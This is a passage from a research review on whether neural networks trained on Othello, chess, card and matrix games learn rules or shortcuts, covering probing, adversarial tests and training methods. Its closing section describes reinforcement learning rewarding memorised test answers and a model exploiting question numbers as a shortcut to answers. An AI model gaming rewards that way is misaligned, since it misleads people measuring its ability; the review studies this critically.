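- *Recall* is the share of the true boundary that the network allows after the first opening but not after the second.
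- *Precision* is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal from the first board but not from the second.

If both openings lead to the same board, the true boundary is empty. The network's precision is 1 if its own boundary is also empty, and 0 otherwise. The compression score is the average over many such pairs.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two of Li and colleagues' networks. The network trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on both. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, the championship network allowed different continuations. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the random-game network still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship network failed immediately.

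The championship network failed much more badly than its legal-move score would suggest, since its top-ranked move was legal about 95% of the time. The gap was even larger in a separate experiment on taxi routes in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the current intersection with 91% accuracy, but the network's compression score was only 0.10. The share of its routes that were valid fell from 99% to 66% when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

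Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks recover more of the underlying structure from random data than from real data. Their Othello comparison is weak evidence for this because the random set contained 20 million games and the championship set about 140,000. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models trained on 200,000 random games chose illegal moves 14% to 21% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% for models trained on all the championship games. A fair comparison would train models on equal numbers of random and championship games and apply the compression and distinction tests to both sets of models.

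The tests also need a probability threshold, because a network gives every move at least a tiny probability. If the threshold is 1%, the championship network may give a legal but terrible move less than that, and the tests would then count the move as disallowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method without them.

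In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa's group proposed an *inductive bias probe*, in which researchers repeatedly train a network on small synthetic datasets and examine how it extends each one to new inputs. In Othello, for example, they could label a few games by some property of the final board and train the network to predict the label. A network that had learned to represent games by their boards should give the same label to a new game that reached one of those boards by a different route, while one that had learned mainly about sequences of moves might give a different label. This tests whether the network's knowledge of the board affects how it generalises, which an ordinary probe can't show.

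### One network, several sets of rules

A network trained only on standard Othello never needs to separate the board from the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks with the same basic design as Othello-GPT on pairs of games:

| Game | Legal moves | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Must trap at least one opposing disc | All change colour |
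| NoMidFlip | Same as Classic | Only the outermost two change colour |
| DelFlank | Must be next to one of the player's own discs | They leave the board |
| Iago | Same as Classic, but with scrambled tokens for the squares | All change colour |

Each mixed network saw 20 million games of each type, without labels to identify them. To compare accuracy across games with different numbers of legal moves, Chawla and colleagues used the score

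α = 1 − KL(P ‖ Q) / KL(P ‖ U),

where P is the correct distribution over next moves, Q is the network's, and U gives every move the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Perfect predictions score 1 and blind guessing scores 0. Every network scored above 0.98 on each of its games, and learning two games lowered the score by only about half a percentage point.

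The mixed networks mostly used the same internal board for both games. Chawla and colleagues could change the board in one game almost as effectively with a probe trained on the other game as with one trained on the same game. Classic and Iago use different tokens for the same square, and the activation directions representing each square had a similarity of only 0.03 across the two games. After a rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment, so the network had learned the same board structure for both.

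The rules of Classic and NoMidFlip conflict more directly. The two games are identical until a player traps three or more discs in a line. In Classic, all the trapped discs change colour, while in NoMidFlip the middle ones do not. The same sequence of moves can then lead to different boards, and later to different legal moves.

Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components in the network's middle layers that helped determine which rules it applied. They tested these components on lists of moves that were legal in both games, and considered only the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in just one game. Moves legal only in the classic game normally received 48% of that probability. Adjusting the components could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

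Switching the components off lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability on moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A test of overall legality would barely reveal this damage, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

The mixture of Classic and DelFlank gave a different result. Some long games are legal under both sets of rules, but random DelFlank play almost never produces them. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in Classic at move 10. On games legal under both, a probe recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%.

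This was a sensible prediction, since such a game was almost certainly Classic. But it also means that the network did not keep an accurate DelFlank board for every valid DelFlank game, which can't be seen from its near-perfect score on random DelFlank games. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games and one network size, so the results might differ for larger or less balanced mixtures.

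### Can researchers detect an illegal move inside the network?

Cao, Hindupur and Ba studied what happens inside Othello-GPT after an illegal move. They divided illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping a disc, and playing a move that would be legal only for the other player. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move.

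One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Othello-GPT's training data contained no illegal moves.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples. They measured how much the activations changed from each move to the next, adjusted for what was normal at that stage of the game, and looked for a point where the changes became unusually small. This method scored a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to about 75% when they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder beforehand. This is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

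The method is too unreliable for judging whether moves are legal. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 37% of legal moves as illegal. It also doesn't show that the network has a general representation of illegality, because any unfamiliar sequence might disturb the activations. Comparing illegal moves with legal moves that are equally improbable under the network's training data would help test this, but such legal moves would be hard to find in random Othello games.

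Cao and colleagues leave open whether the differences they detected affect the network's later moves. Researchers could test this by changing the activations so that a probe classifies a legal move as illegal, as Li and colleagues did with individual discs, and checking whether the network's predictions change.

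## Do chess-trained models apply rules or recall positions?

The Othello experiments tested only whether a network follows the rules of a game. Chess researchers also want to know how well a model plays, which they have to measure separately. They can check exactly whether a move is legal, but they depend on an engine such as Stockfish to judge how good it is, and the engine may rank one of several equally good moves above the others. Human games are a further problem because a language model may have seen the best reply to a well-known position many times in the published games, opening manuals and forum discussions that are common in training text.

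Many of the illegal moves in these studies break the rules that protect the king. A player whose king is under attack is in *check* and must end the attack on their next move by moving the king, blocking the attack or capturing the attacker. Players also may not expose their own king to attack, so a piece that shields its king from an attacker is *pinned* and can't leave the line between them. To apply these rules, you have to consider pieces other than the one you are moving.

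### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained on about 525 million positions from online games, each paired with the move that Stockfish rated best. The network received the current board as input, so it didn't have to work out the position from a list of moves, as Othello-GPT did. Its output was not restricted to legal moves.

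Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions, which made up less than 0.5% of the data, arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and its owner exchanges it for another piece. The researchers used positions of these kinds as tests.

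Another test of the network used starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In the most extreme test, White had 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, and Black had only a king.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
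| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many rooks and knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network can't have recalled a whole position with three queens, because its training data contained none. Its moves on such boards were legal 97% of the time, which is good evidence that it learned how pieces move and could apply this to new combinations of them. It also found the entire solution to 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. But in a puzzle, one move is usually much better than the rest, which makes it easier to agree with Stockfish.

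The Chess960 score is weaker evidence. All 16 pawn moves are legal in every starting position, so a network that always moved the pawn from e2 to e4 would score 100% however the pieces were shuffled. The tested network's move was also among Stockfish's top ten 89% of the time. But Mészáros and colleagues note that neither the network nor Stockfish moved a pawn one square in these positions, which leaves at most 12 moves. A random choice among 12 would be in the top ten about 83% of the time.

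On the boards with many rooks and knights, Black has only a king, so White can't be in check or have pinned pieces. The network still made an illegal move about one time in ten. It agreed with Stockfish 2% of the time, but that figure may make its play look worse than it was, since White's advantage is so large that many other moves probably win too.

Although 99.6% of its moves on the unfamiliar puzzles were legal, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece. The model's error rate was 1.2% on the 342 positions with a pinned piece and zero on the others.

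Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play full games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing all of them, it came last. 99.4% of its moves were legal in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde, so it followed the rules much better than it adapted its strategy. Against opponents on the website Lichess, its Chess960 rating was about the same as its standard rating. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games.

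The version of this study published in 2026, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's rule-based reasoning as robust. That seems fair for how pieces move, but the extreme boards don't test check or pins.

### Scattered pieces

General-purpose language models made far more illegal moves when Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested them on unfamiliar positions. The researchers couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they estimated how familiar a position was from a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They built three sets of 500 positions:

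- *Common openings* appear in at least 1,000 games in the database.
- *Random play* positions come from ten random legal moves by each player and do not appear in the database.
- *Scattered pieces* positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The table shows how often each model chose an illegal move. The GPT rows use moves written as a start and end square, and the last two rows use standard chess notation.

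| Model | Common openings | Random play | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 28% | 68% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2% | 17% | 72% |

(Claude's 72% includes 200 answers that reached a length limit. Without them, the figure is 54%.)

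Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalise, because the rules of chess are the same in every position. But the player to move was in check, which restricts the legal moves, in 54% of the scattered positions, compared with 3.4% of the random-play positions and 0.4% of the common openings. Depending on the model, positions where the player was in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on scattered boards. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning broke the rules in 21.9% of the scattered positions where it was in check and 0.9% of those where it was not.

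Unfamiliar positions still seem to be harder for the models. When Pleiss and colleagues looked only at positions without a check, every model made more illegal moves on scattered boards than after random play. GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. They also cite an experiment in which expert and novice players detected checks in an unfamiliar notation with an error rate below 1%. That was a simpler task, however, and no one has tested people on the scattered boards.

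The evidence on quality of play is harder to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened Stockfish's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn, capping the loss at 1,000 and giving illegal moves that maximum. By this measure, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than random legal play everywhere except in common openings. But the random player chose from a list of legal moves, so it never received the penalty for illegal ones.

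With illegal moves excluded, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 points per move in common openings, 292 after random play and 537 on scattered boards. None of the GPT models with minimal or no reasoning did better than random play on the scattered boards, which the paper describes as a "collapse" to random play.

The comparison may still be unfair to the models. When a player in check has only one legal move, the random player always plays it and loses nothing. Such positions lower the random player's average loss, but a model's average excludes any that it answers with an illegal move. Scoring both on the same positions would be fairer. The sets also differ in difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 points across the three sets.

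With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss on legal moves fell to 9, 70 and 186. Pleiss and colleagues found that each extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain on less familiar positions, and they describe current reasoning methods as "amplifiers of memorization". That description seems too strong, because reasoning eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves in the random-play positions, none of which appeared in the database. The gain per token could also be smaller because harder positions take longer to work out.

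### A small network that beats larger ones at puzzles

In *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026), KinGPT, a network with 25 million parameters, beat much larger language models at chess puzzles. Tang trained it on about 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves. Nearly all the positions came from the Lichess puzzle database, and the rest from games between versions of Stockfish.

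Tang tested it on 300 puzzles with checkmate in one, two or three moves, containing 600 positions in total, and compared it mainly with ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on chess games, puzzles and websites.

| Model | Legal moves | Correct moves | Whole puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, trained on puzzles and games | 99.5% | 84.6% | 74.5% |
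| ChessGPT, base version | 83.7% | 27.9% | 16.1% |
| KinGPT, trained only on games | 28.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

KinGPT also chose the right first move in about 70% of puzzles on 20 themes, compared with a reported average of 48% to 54% for C1-4B, a chess-trained language model with 4 billion parameters. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles, so this comparison is less exact.

Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained models. A high puzzle score is weak evidence of general chess ability, since a tiny network trained for puzzles can get one. But the results don't establish how any of the models finds its moves. KinGPT might recognise common checkmating patterns, or it might have learned to check whether the king can escape. Tang removed exact copies of the test positions from the training data, but the test puzzles were still a random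 held-out set from the same database.

The version of KinGPT trained only on games may have scored poorly because it had too little data or because it memorised what it had. It had only 54,681 training positions, about 250 times fewer than the best version, and was trained long enough to see each one thousands of times. Its score therefore doesn't establish that KinGPT's skill fails to transfer. Tang could test the puzzle-trained version on ordinary game positions, or on the unfamiliar boards that Mészáros and colleagues used, to find out whether it had learned only puzzles.

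Tang found direct evidence that ChessGPT's puzzle score is fragile. ChessGPT's developers had reported that accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included an evaluation of the position, which in these puzzles reveals how many moves away checkmate is. On Tang's puzzles, including the evaluation raised accuracy only from 27.9% to 30.5%.

### Searching for an illegal move

An average score measures how often a model fails on a sample of positions, but an opponent who can choose the position may find failures much more often. If a model makes an illegal move in one position in 1,000, scattered at random, it has about a 4% chance of making one over 40 turns against an ordinary opponent. But an opponent with 30 legal moves per turn who can test the model's reply to each before moving can check 1,200 positions in 40 turns. The chance of finding at least one illegal reply is then 1 −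 0.999^1200, or about 70%.

Balogh and Jelasity used such a search in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves, then had a program play White against them. At each turn, the program considered every legal move and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The program won if the network made an illegal move.

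The networks trained on the largest datasets had chosen legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. The table shows how often two of them made an illegal move at some point in a game:

| White's moves | Network trained on 10 million random games | Network trained on 16 million human games | Same human-game network, after 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
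| Chosen to cause an illegal reply | 97% | 38–39% | 86% |

In the first two columns, each game began with ten moves from the network's own training data. The human-game network seemed fairly reliable from these openings, but it failed much more often after 60 random moves, even when White wasn't trying to cause errors. Balogh and Jelasity think that the network's moves usually lead back to familiar positions. If so, a test in which it plays both sides would overestimate how well it has learned the rules.

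A single illegal move proves that a network hasn't learned the exact rules. Even if the attack often succeeds, the network may not be using a shortcut, because the search would also find rare errors with no common cause. To identify a shortcut, researchers would need to examine the positions where the network fails and use what they learn to predict its illegal moves in new positions.

Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game was longer than any in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the networks don't represent the board independently of the game's length. But networks of this design learn a separate vector for each place in the text, and the vectors for places beyond the end of the longest training game would not have been trained. The networks could therefore fail on longer games even if their method of tracking the board was sound.

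They also tried choosing moves that would confuse a probe trained to read the board from the network's activations. This attack was weak. About 80% of the illegal moves the human-game network made under it were also illegal on the board the probe read, so its activations often contained enough information to rule out the move it chose.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes recover plays little part in choosing moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), by contrast, reports changing a chess network's moves by changing its internal representation of the board. The results may differ because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer. If the network uses its board in earlier layers, a copy that remains in the last layer may no longer affect the move.

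### The plus sign

Those networks read moves as pairs of squares, with nothing to mark a check. Standard chess notation adds "+" to a move that gives check, or "#" if it is checkmate, so "Nd4+" means that a knight moves to d4 and attacks the king. The symbol is redundant because you can see the check on the board. But a network trained on ordinary game records could use it as a cue instead of looking for attacks on the king.

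In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg tested whether a network depends on the "+" that marks a check in chess notation. They used a small eight-layer model that Adam Karvonen had trained to predict human games one character at a time. It is also called ChessGPT but is unrelated to the 3-billion-parameter model that Tang tested. When they deleted the "+" from a move that gave check, the share of legal replies fell from about 100% to 60%, and thirty internal features that normally signal a check almost never activated.

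When Kutasov and Steinberg cut off the text just before a "+", the symbol that marks a check, the network correctly predicted the symbol about 97% of the time. It had evidently learned to detect when a move gives check, but it relied heavily on the written symbol when choosing the reply. They describe the project as five days of work that may contain bugs.

A later replication supports the main result. Yusuf, in *Checking out models*, reports that the same network chose legal moves in 99.3% of check positions with the symbol and 57.6% without it. Yusuf's team then fine-tuned the network on 10,000 games with every "+" removed:

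| Network | With "+" | Without "+" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 57.6% | 41.7 points |
| Fine-tuned | 97.9% | 92.2% | 5.7 points |

Yusuf suggests that the fine-tuning forced the network to develop a new way to compute checks. But the original network could already predict the "+", so the fine-tuning may only have taught it to use that ability when the symbol was missing. This would help explain why 10,000 games had such a large effect on a network that had trained on about 16 million.

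In the original training data, a move without a "+" never gave an ordinary check, so deleting the symbol both removes a cue and falsely indicates that the king is safe. The test therefore puts the notation in conflict with the board, which shows a check. The network still chose a legal move more than half the time. Some of those moves could have been legal by luck, but Kutasov and Steinberg would have expected a larger drop if the network had ignored the check completely.

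The opposite conflict test would add a false "+" to a quiet move and check whether the original network responds as if its king were under attack. Yusuf's team instead fine-tuned a network on games with random plus signs, and its rate of legal moves fell to about 50%, whether or not the test games contained them. Yusuf takes this as evidence that the network relies deeply on the symbol. It could also mean that the fine-tuning damaged the network, especially since removing the "x" that marks captures from the fine-tuning data caused a similar drop.

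### Why the studies reach different conclusions

An illegal move can have different causes in these studies. Mészáros and colleagues' network received a description of the board and was trained on half a billion descriptions in the same format. GPT-5 and Claude received the same kind of description but, as general-purpose models, may have misread it. Balogh and Jelasity's networks had to work out the board from the moves, so they could have lost track of a piece and then applied the rules correctly to the wrong board. Researchers could separate these causes in a language model by asking it to write out the board before it chooses a move.

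The positions are also unfamiliar in different ways, so the 97% legality in one study doesn't contradict the 35% in another. A board with a third queen may otherwise look like an ordinary game, and the extra queen moves like any other. Scattering the pieces removes most of the familiar structure and often leaves the player in check.

The evidence on legality fairly consistently suggests that models learn how pieces move better than how the king must be protected. Mészáros and colleagues' network handled new combinations of pieces well but sometimes moved pinned ones. Most of the language models' illegal moves on scattered boards came when they were in check, and Karvonen's network often missed a check when the "+" was removed. A model that had learned only how pieces move could still get a high legality score on common positions, because the king's safety rarely limits the player's choice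 there. Researchers could detect this coarse heuristic by reporting legality scores separately for positions with a check, with a pinned piece, and with neither.

Another way to test whether a model applies rules or follows habits is to change the rules. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that removes neighbouring pieces, so a capture that is excellent in standard chess may be disastrous. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, by Co and Konuganti, proposes selecting positions where standard chess habits conflict with the new rule. In other positions, a model could ignore the explosions and still choose a good move.

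## Which training choices favour the rule over the shortcut?

Developers can influence what a network learns through their choice of training examples, training method and input format. For example, fine-tuning Karvonen's chess network on 10,000 games without the plus signs that mark checks made it much better at answering unmarked checks.

### How exceptions push a network towards the rule

Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, strengthens whatever lowers the loss fastest. This is often a shortcut, because a shortcut usually takes fewer steps to compute than the rule. What the network learns next depends on the *exceptions*, the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

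Suppose each question has two possible answers, every training label is correct, and 30% of the examples are exceptions. If the network assigns probability p to the correct answer, the example pushes it towards that answer with a strength of 1 − p, which is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for that answer. So an example that the network already answers correctly and confidently has almost no effect.

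At the start of training the network guesses, so every example pushes with a strength of 0.5. All of them push towards the rule, so its average push is 0.5. For the shortcut, 70% of examples push towards it and the other 30% push against it, so its average push is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both were equally easy to compute, the network would learn the rule faster.

A network that has learned only the shortcut gets its lowest loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 70%. Ordinary examples then push with a strength of 0.3, and exceptions with a strength of 0.7. For the shortcut, these pushes cancel out, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. For the rule, they add up to 0.42. If a share e of the examples are exceptions, the push that remains is 2e(1 − e):

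| Share of exceptions | Push towards the rule at the start | Push once the network has learned the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

Half of the remaining push comes from ordinary examples, but only because the exceptions stop the network from becoming fully confident in the shortcut's answers. The push would disappear if there were no exceptions or if the network memorised them, so their number matters as well as their share. For example, MNLI has 261 exceptions to the word-overlap heuristic, few enough for a large network to memorise.

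This calculation treats each procedure as a single connection that can grow stronger. A real rule may have several steps that don't help until all of them work, as with parity. In that case, even many exceptions to the shortcut may not be enough for the model to learn the rule.

### When most of the labels follow the shortcut

Cao and colleagues used a different 70/30 mixture in their experiment on adding two numbers. For pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, 70% of the training labels follow it anyway. For example, 6 and 2 add up to 8, but their label is "10 or more" about seven times out of ten. If all 100 pairs are equally common, a network that adds perfectly will match 82.5% of the training labels, while one that checks only the first number will match 92.5%. Standard training's score of 3.2% on misleading pairs is therefore what you would expect from a network that fits its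 data well.

To favour the rule, the network needs some other information about which labels to trust. The method in the paper gets this from 500 validation examples whose labels all follow the rule:

1. For each training example, it calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which the example would change the weights. It measures the similarity A between this direction and the average direction for the validation examples.
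2. It calculates R, the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning before it.
3. It gives the example a weight of e^(−3S), where S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5). An example with A = −0.2 and R = 0.7 has a weight of only 0.12.
4. If A is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation direction. If R is above 0.5, it halves the part that comes from the answer.

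Step 4 makes sense when A is negative, because the removed part would have made the network worse on the validation examples. But when A is between 0 and 0.3, the formula removes a change that would have helped.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on two more tasks with yes-or-no answers. In the financial task, a company complies with a regulation if its margin is at least 5 and its debt is below 5, and the shortcut checks whether its revenue is at least 5. In the causal task, the rule requires one variable to be at least 5 and another to be below 3, while the shortcut checks whether a correlation score is at least 5. The table shows accuracy on questions where the shortcut is wrong:

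| Task | Standard training | Best of the other methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 3.2% | 50.4% | 95.8% |
| Financial | 28.6% | 68.4% | 78.8% |
| Causal | 26.4% | 69.2% | 89.0% |

Accuracy on the "clean" questions also rose, from 62–78% to 89–98%. The paper defines clean questions as those where the shortcut is right, but a network that follows the shortcut should score nearly 100% on them. Standard training's clean scores are closer to what such a network would score on a random sample of all questions (about 76%, 64% and 63%, if every number from 0 to 9 is equally likely).

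The improvement is large, but the tasks are tiny and the network has only 3.2 million parameters. There are only 100 possible sums, so the 2,000 training examples probably include all of them, and the network could score 98% by memorising a table. The 500 validation examples alone would include about 99 of the 100 sums. A network trained directly on those 500 examples might do just as well, and would be an obvious comparison. The gain may also be less stable than it appears in the main results. The chosen settings averaged 74.2% on misleading questions during the paper's search for the best settings, compared with 87.9% in the main results.

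### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a card game called GeneralPoints to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers.

The player receives four cards and must use each number exactly once in an equation that equals 24. The prompt gives the values of the face cards. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, while in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a queen, 2, 3 and 4, a correct answer is 10 × 3 − 2 − 4 under the training rule and 12 × 2 × (4 − 3) under the test rule, so a model that still counts the queen as 10 in the test will fail.

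Chu and colleagues also used a navigation task. They trained models to give compass directions, such as "north", and tested them with relative ones, such as "slightly left". They started from a version of Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters that had already had some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with one method or the other, using equal amounts of computing. The table gives success rates under the changed rules (for navigation, the share of individual steps that were correct):

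| Task | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning did better on every task, but "generalizes" overstates its score of 15% on the card game. The score of 1.3% on navigation doesn't necessarily mean that the model had lost the ability to navigate, because a model that answered "north" when only relative directions were valid would be wrong at every step.

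In the training data for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, face cards were always worth 10, so reading their values in the prompt gave a model no advantage. The starting model may already have been able to read them, and reinforcement learning may have preserved this ability because it trains on the model's own answers and so changes the model less. Chu and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish this. It would help to repeat the supervised fine-tuning with face-card values that vary between examples.

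The advantage of reinforcement learning also depended on the number of checks allowed and the amount of supervised fine-tuning beforehand. After each wrong answer, a checking program gave the model feedback and let it try again. Success under the changed rule rose by 6.0 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.5 points with one. Reinforcement learning failed completely without some prior supervised fine-tuning, because the original model's rambling responses earned no usable reward. It also failed to repair a model that had received too much supervised fine-tuning.

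*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning. It proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap in generalisation between the two methods.

### Fresh games with exact answers

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking when every training example was a new game. In their games, one player chooses a row in a table of numbers while the other chooses a column. The row player receives the number where the row and column meet, and the column player loses the same amount. Each player can choose moves at random with chosen probabilities, and in an *equilibrium* neither can gain by changing only their own probabilities.

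*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. If A is the table, and p and q are the row and column players' probabilities for each move, it is

E = max(Aq) − min(pᵀA),

which is the total the players could gain by each switching to their best reply. In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the row player always shows heads and the column player mixes evenly, the column player could gain 1 by always showing tails, so E is 1. Nie and colleagues divide E by twice the range of the payoffs, which gives 0.25 here, and count anything below 0.10 as a success. This is fairly lenient, because showing heads anywhere between 30% and 70% of the time would pass.

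They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model from Alibaba, on random games with two or three moves per player. For supervised fine-tuning, a solver supplied an equilibrium for each game. For reinforcement learning, the model received only a reward that rose as exploitability fell. They then tested it on larger games. The "best of four" rows count a game as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, and the training results are averages over three runs:

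| | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, best of four | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Supervised, best of four | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Reinforcement, best of four | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |
| Supervised, first attempt | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Reinforcement, first attempt | 77% | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| Always choosing the safest single move | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |

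Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning at every size. Reinforcement learning was also much less consistent, and its three runs scored 58%, 40% and 14% on 5 × 5 games. The contrast with the card game fits the idea that varied data matters more than the training method, since fresh tables left the supervised model no fixed payoffs to memorise. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison.

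The models clearly learned something that transfers to larger games, but it may have been a coarse heuristic. The last row of the table shows the results for a player who always picks the move with the best worst case. Since this strategy gives one answer per game, it is fair to compare it with the models' first attempts. On 5 × 5 games, the supervised model's five-point lead over this strategy is within the uncertainty of a 50-game test, and the reinforcement-learning model did worse than the strategy.

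Nie and colleagues report that reordering the moves or rescaling the payoffs hardly changed the quality of the models' answers. They take this as evidence that the models learned a real algorithm, but a model using the safest-move heuristic would pass the same tests. A separate score for games in which a good strategy has to mix moves would be more informative.

Both models failed almost completely on 12 × 12 games. To test whether size alone was the problem, Nie and colleagues hid 3 × 3 games inside 12 × 12 tables by adding moves that no sensible player would choose. The supervised model solved 95% of these, compared with 1% of ordinary 12 × 12 games, so it could read a large table and write a long answer. But the added moves had payoffs below anything in the original game, so the model may have excluded them simply by noticing extreme numbers.

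Training on games with three to five moves raised the supervised model's success on 7 × 7 games from 32% to 62%. But none of its answers to 12 × 12 games were then valid, compared with 99% after training on smaller games. Training with written working raised that share to 93%, but the model solved only 4% of the games.

Nie and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to generalise better to new kinds of payoff. A tiny change to a payoff table can make a solver switch to a very different equilibrium, but it only slightly changes the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies. On 8 × 8 games with payoffs drawn from a bell curve, however, supervised fine-tuning averaged 49% and reinforcement learning 36%, with a spread of 29 points between runs.

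### When rewards bring back memorised answers

A program that checks only the final answer rewards a remembered answer as much as a calculated one. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen recall if the model has already seen the questions. It can also teach a new shortcut, as it did when Zhang, Liu and colleagues used each question's answer as its question number.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, studied a case in which Qwen2.5-Math, another Alibaba model, improved on standard mathematics tests even when its rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do.

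Yan and colleagues argue that the training activated answers Qwen had memorised. During training, Qwen got better at predicting the correct answers to MATH-500, a test it had probably seen before, but worse at predicting the full text of the questions and answers. Llama and OLMo, which showed no sign of having memorised the test, got worse at predicting both the answers and the full text. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen improved only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers attribute that gain to better formatting and abilities Qwen already had.

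They also restored parts of three middle layers to their state before reinforcement learning. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they had classified as memorised, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. This suggests these layers matter more for MATH-500, the older test.

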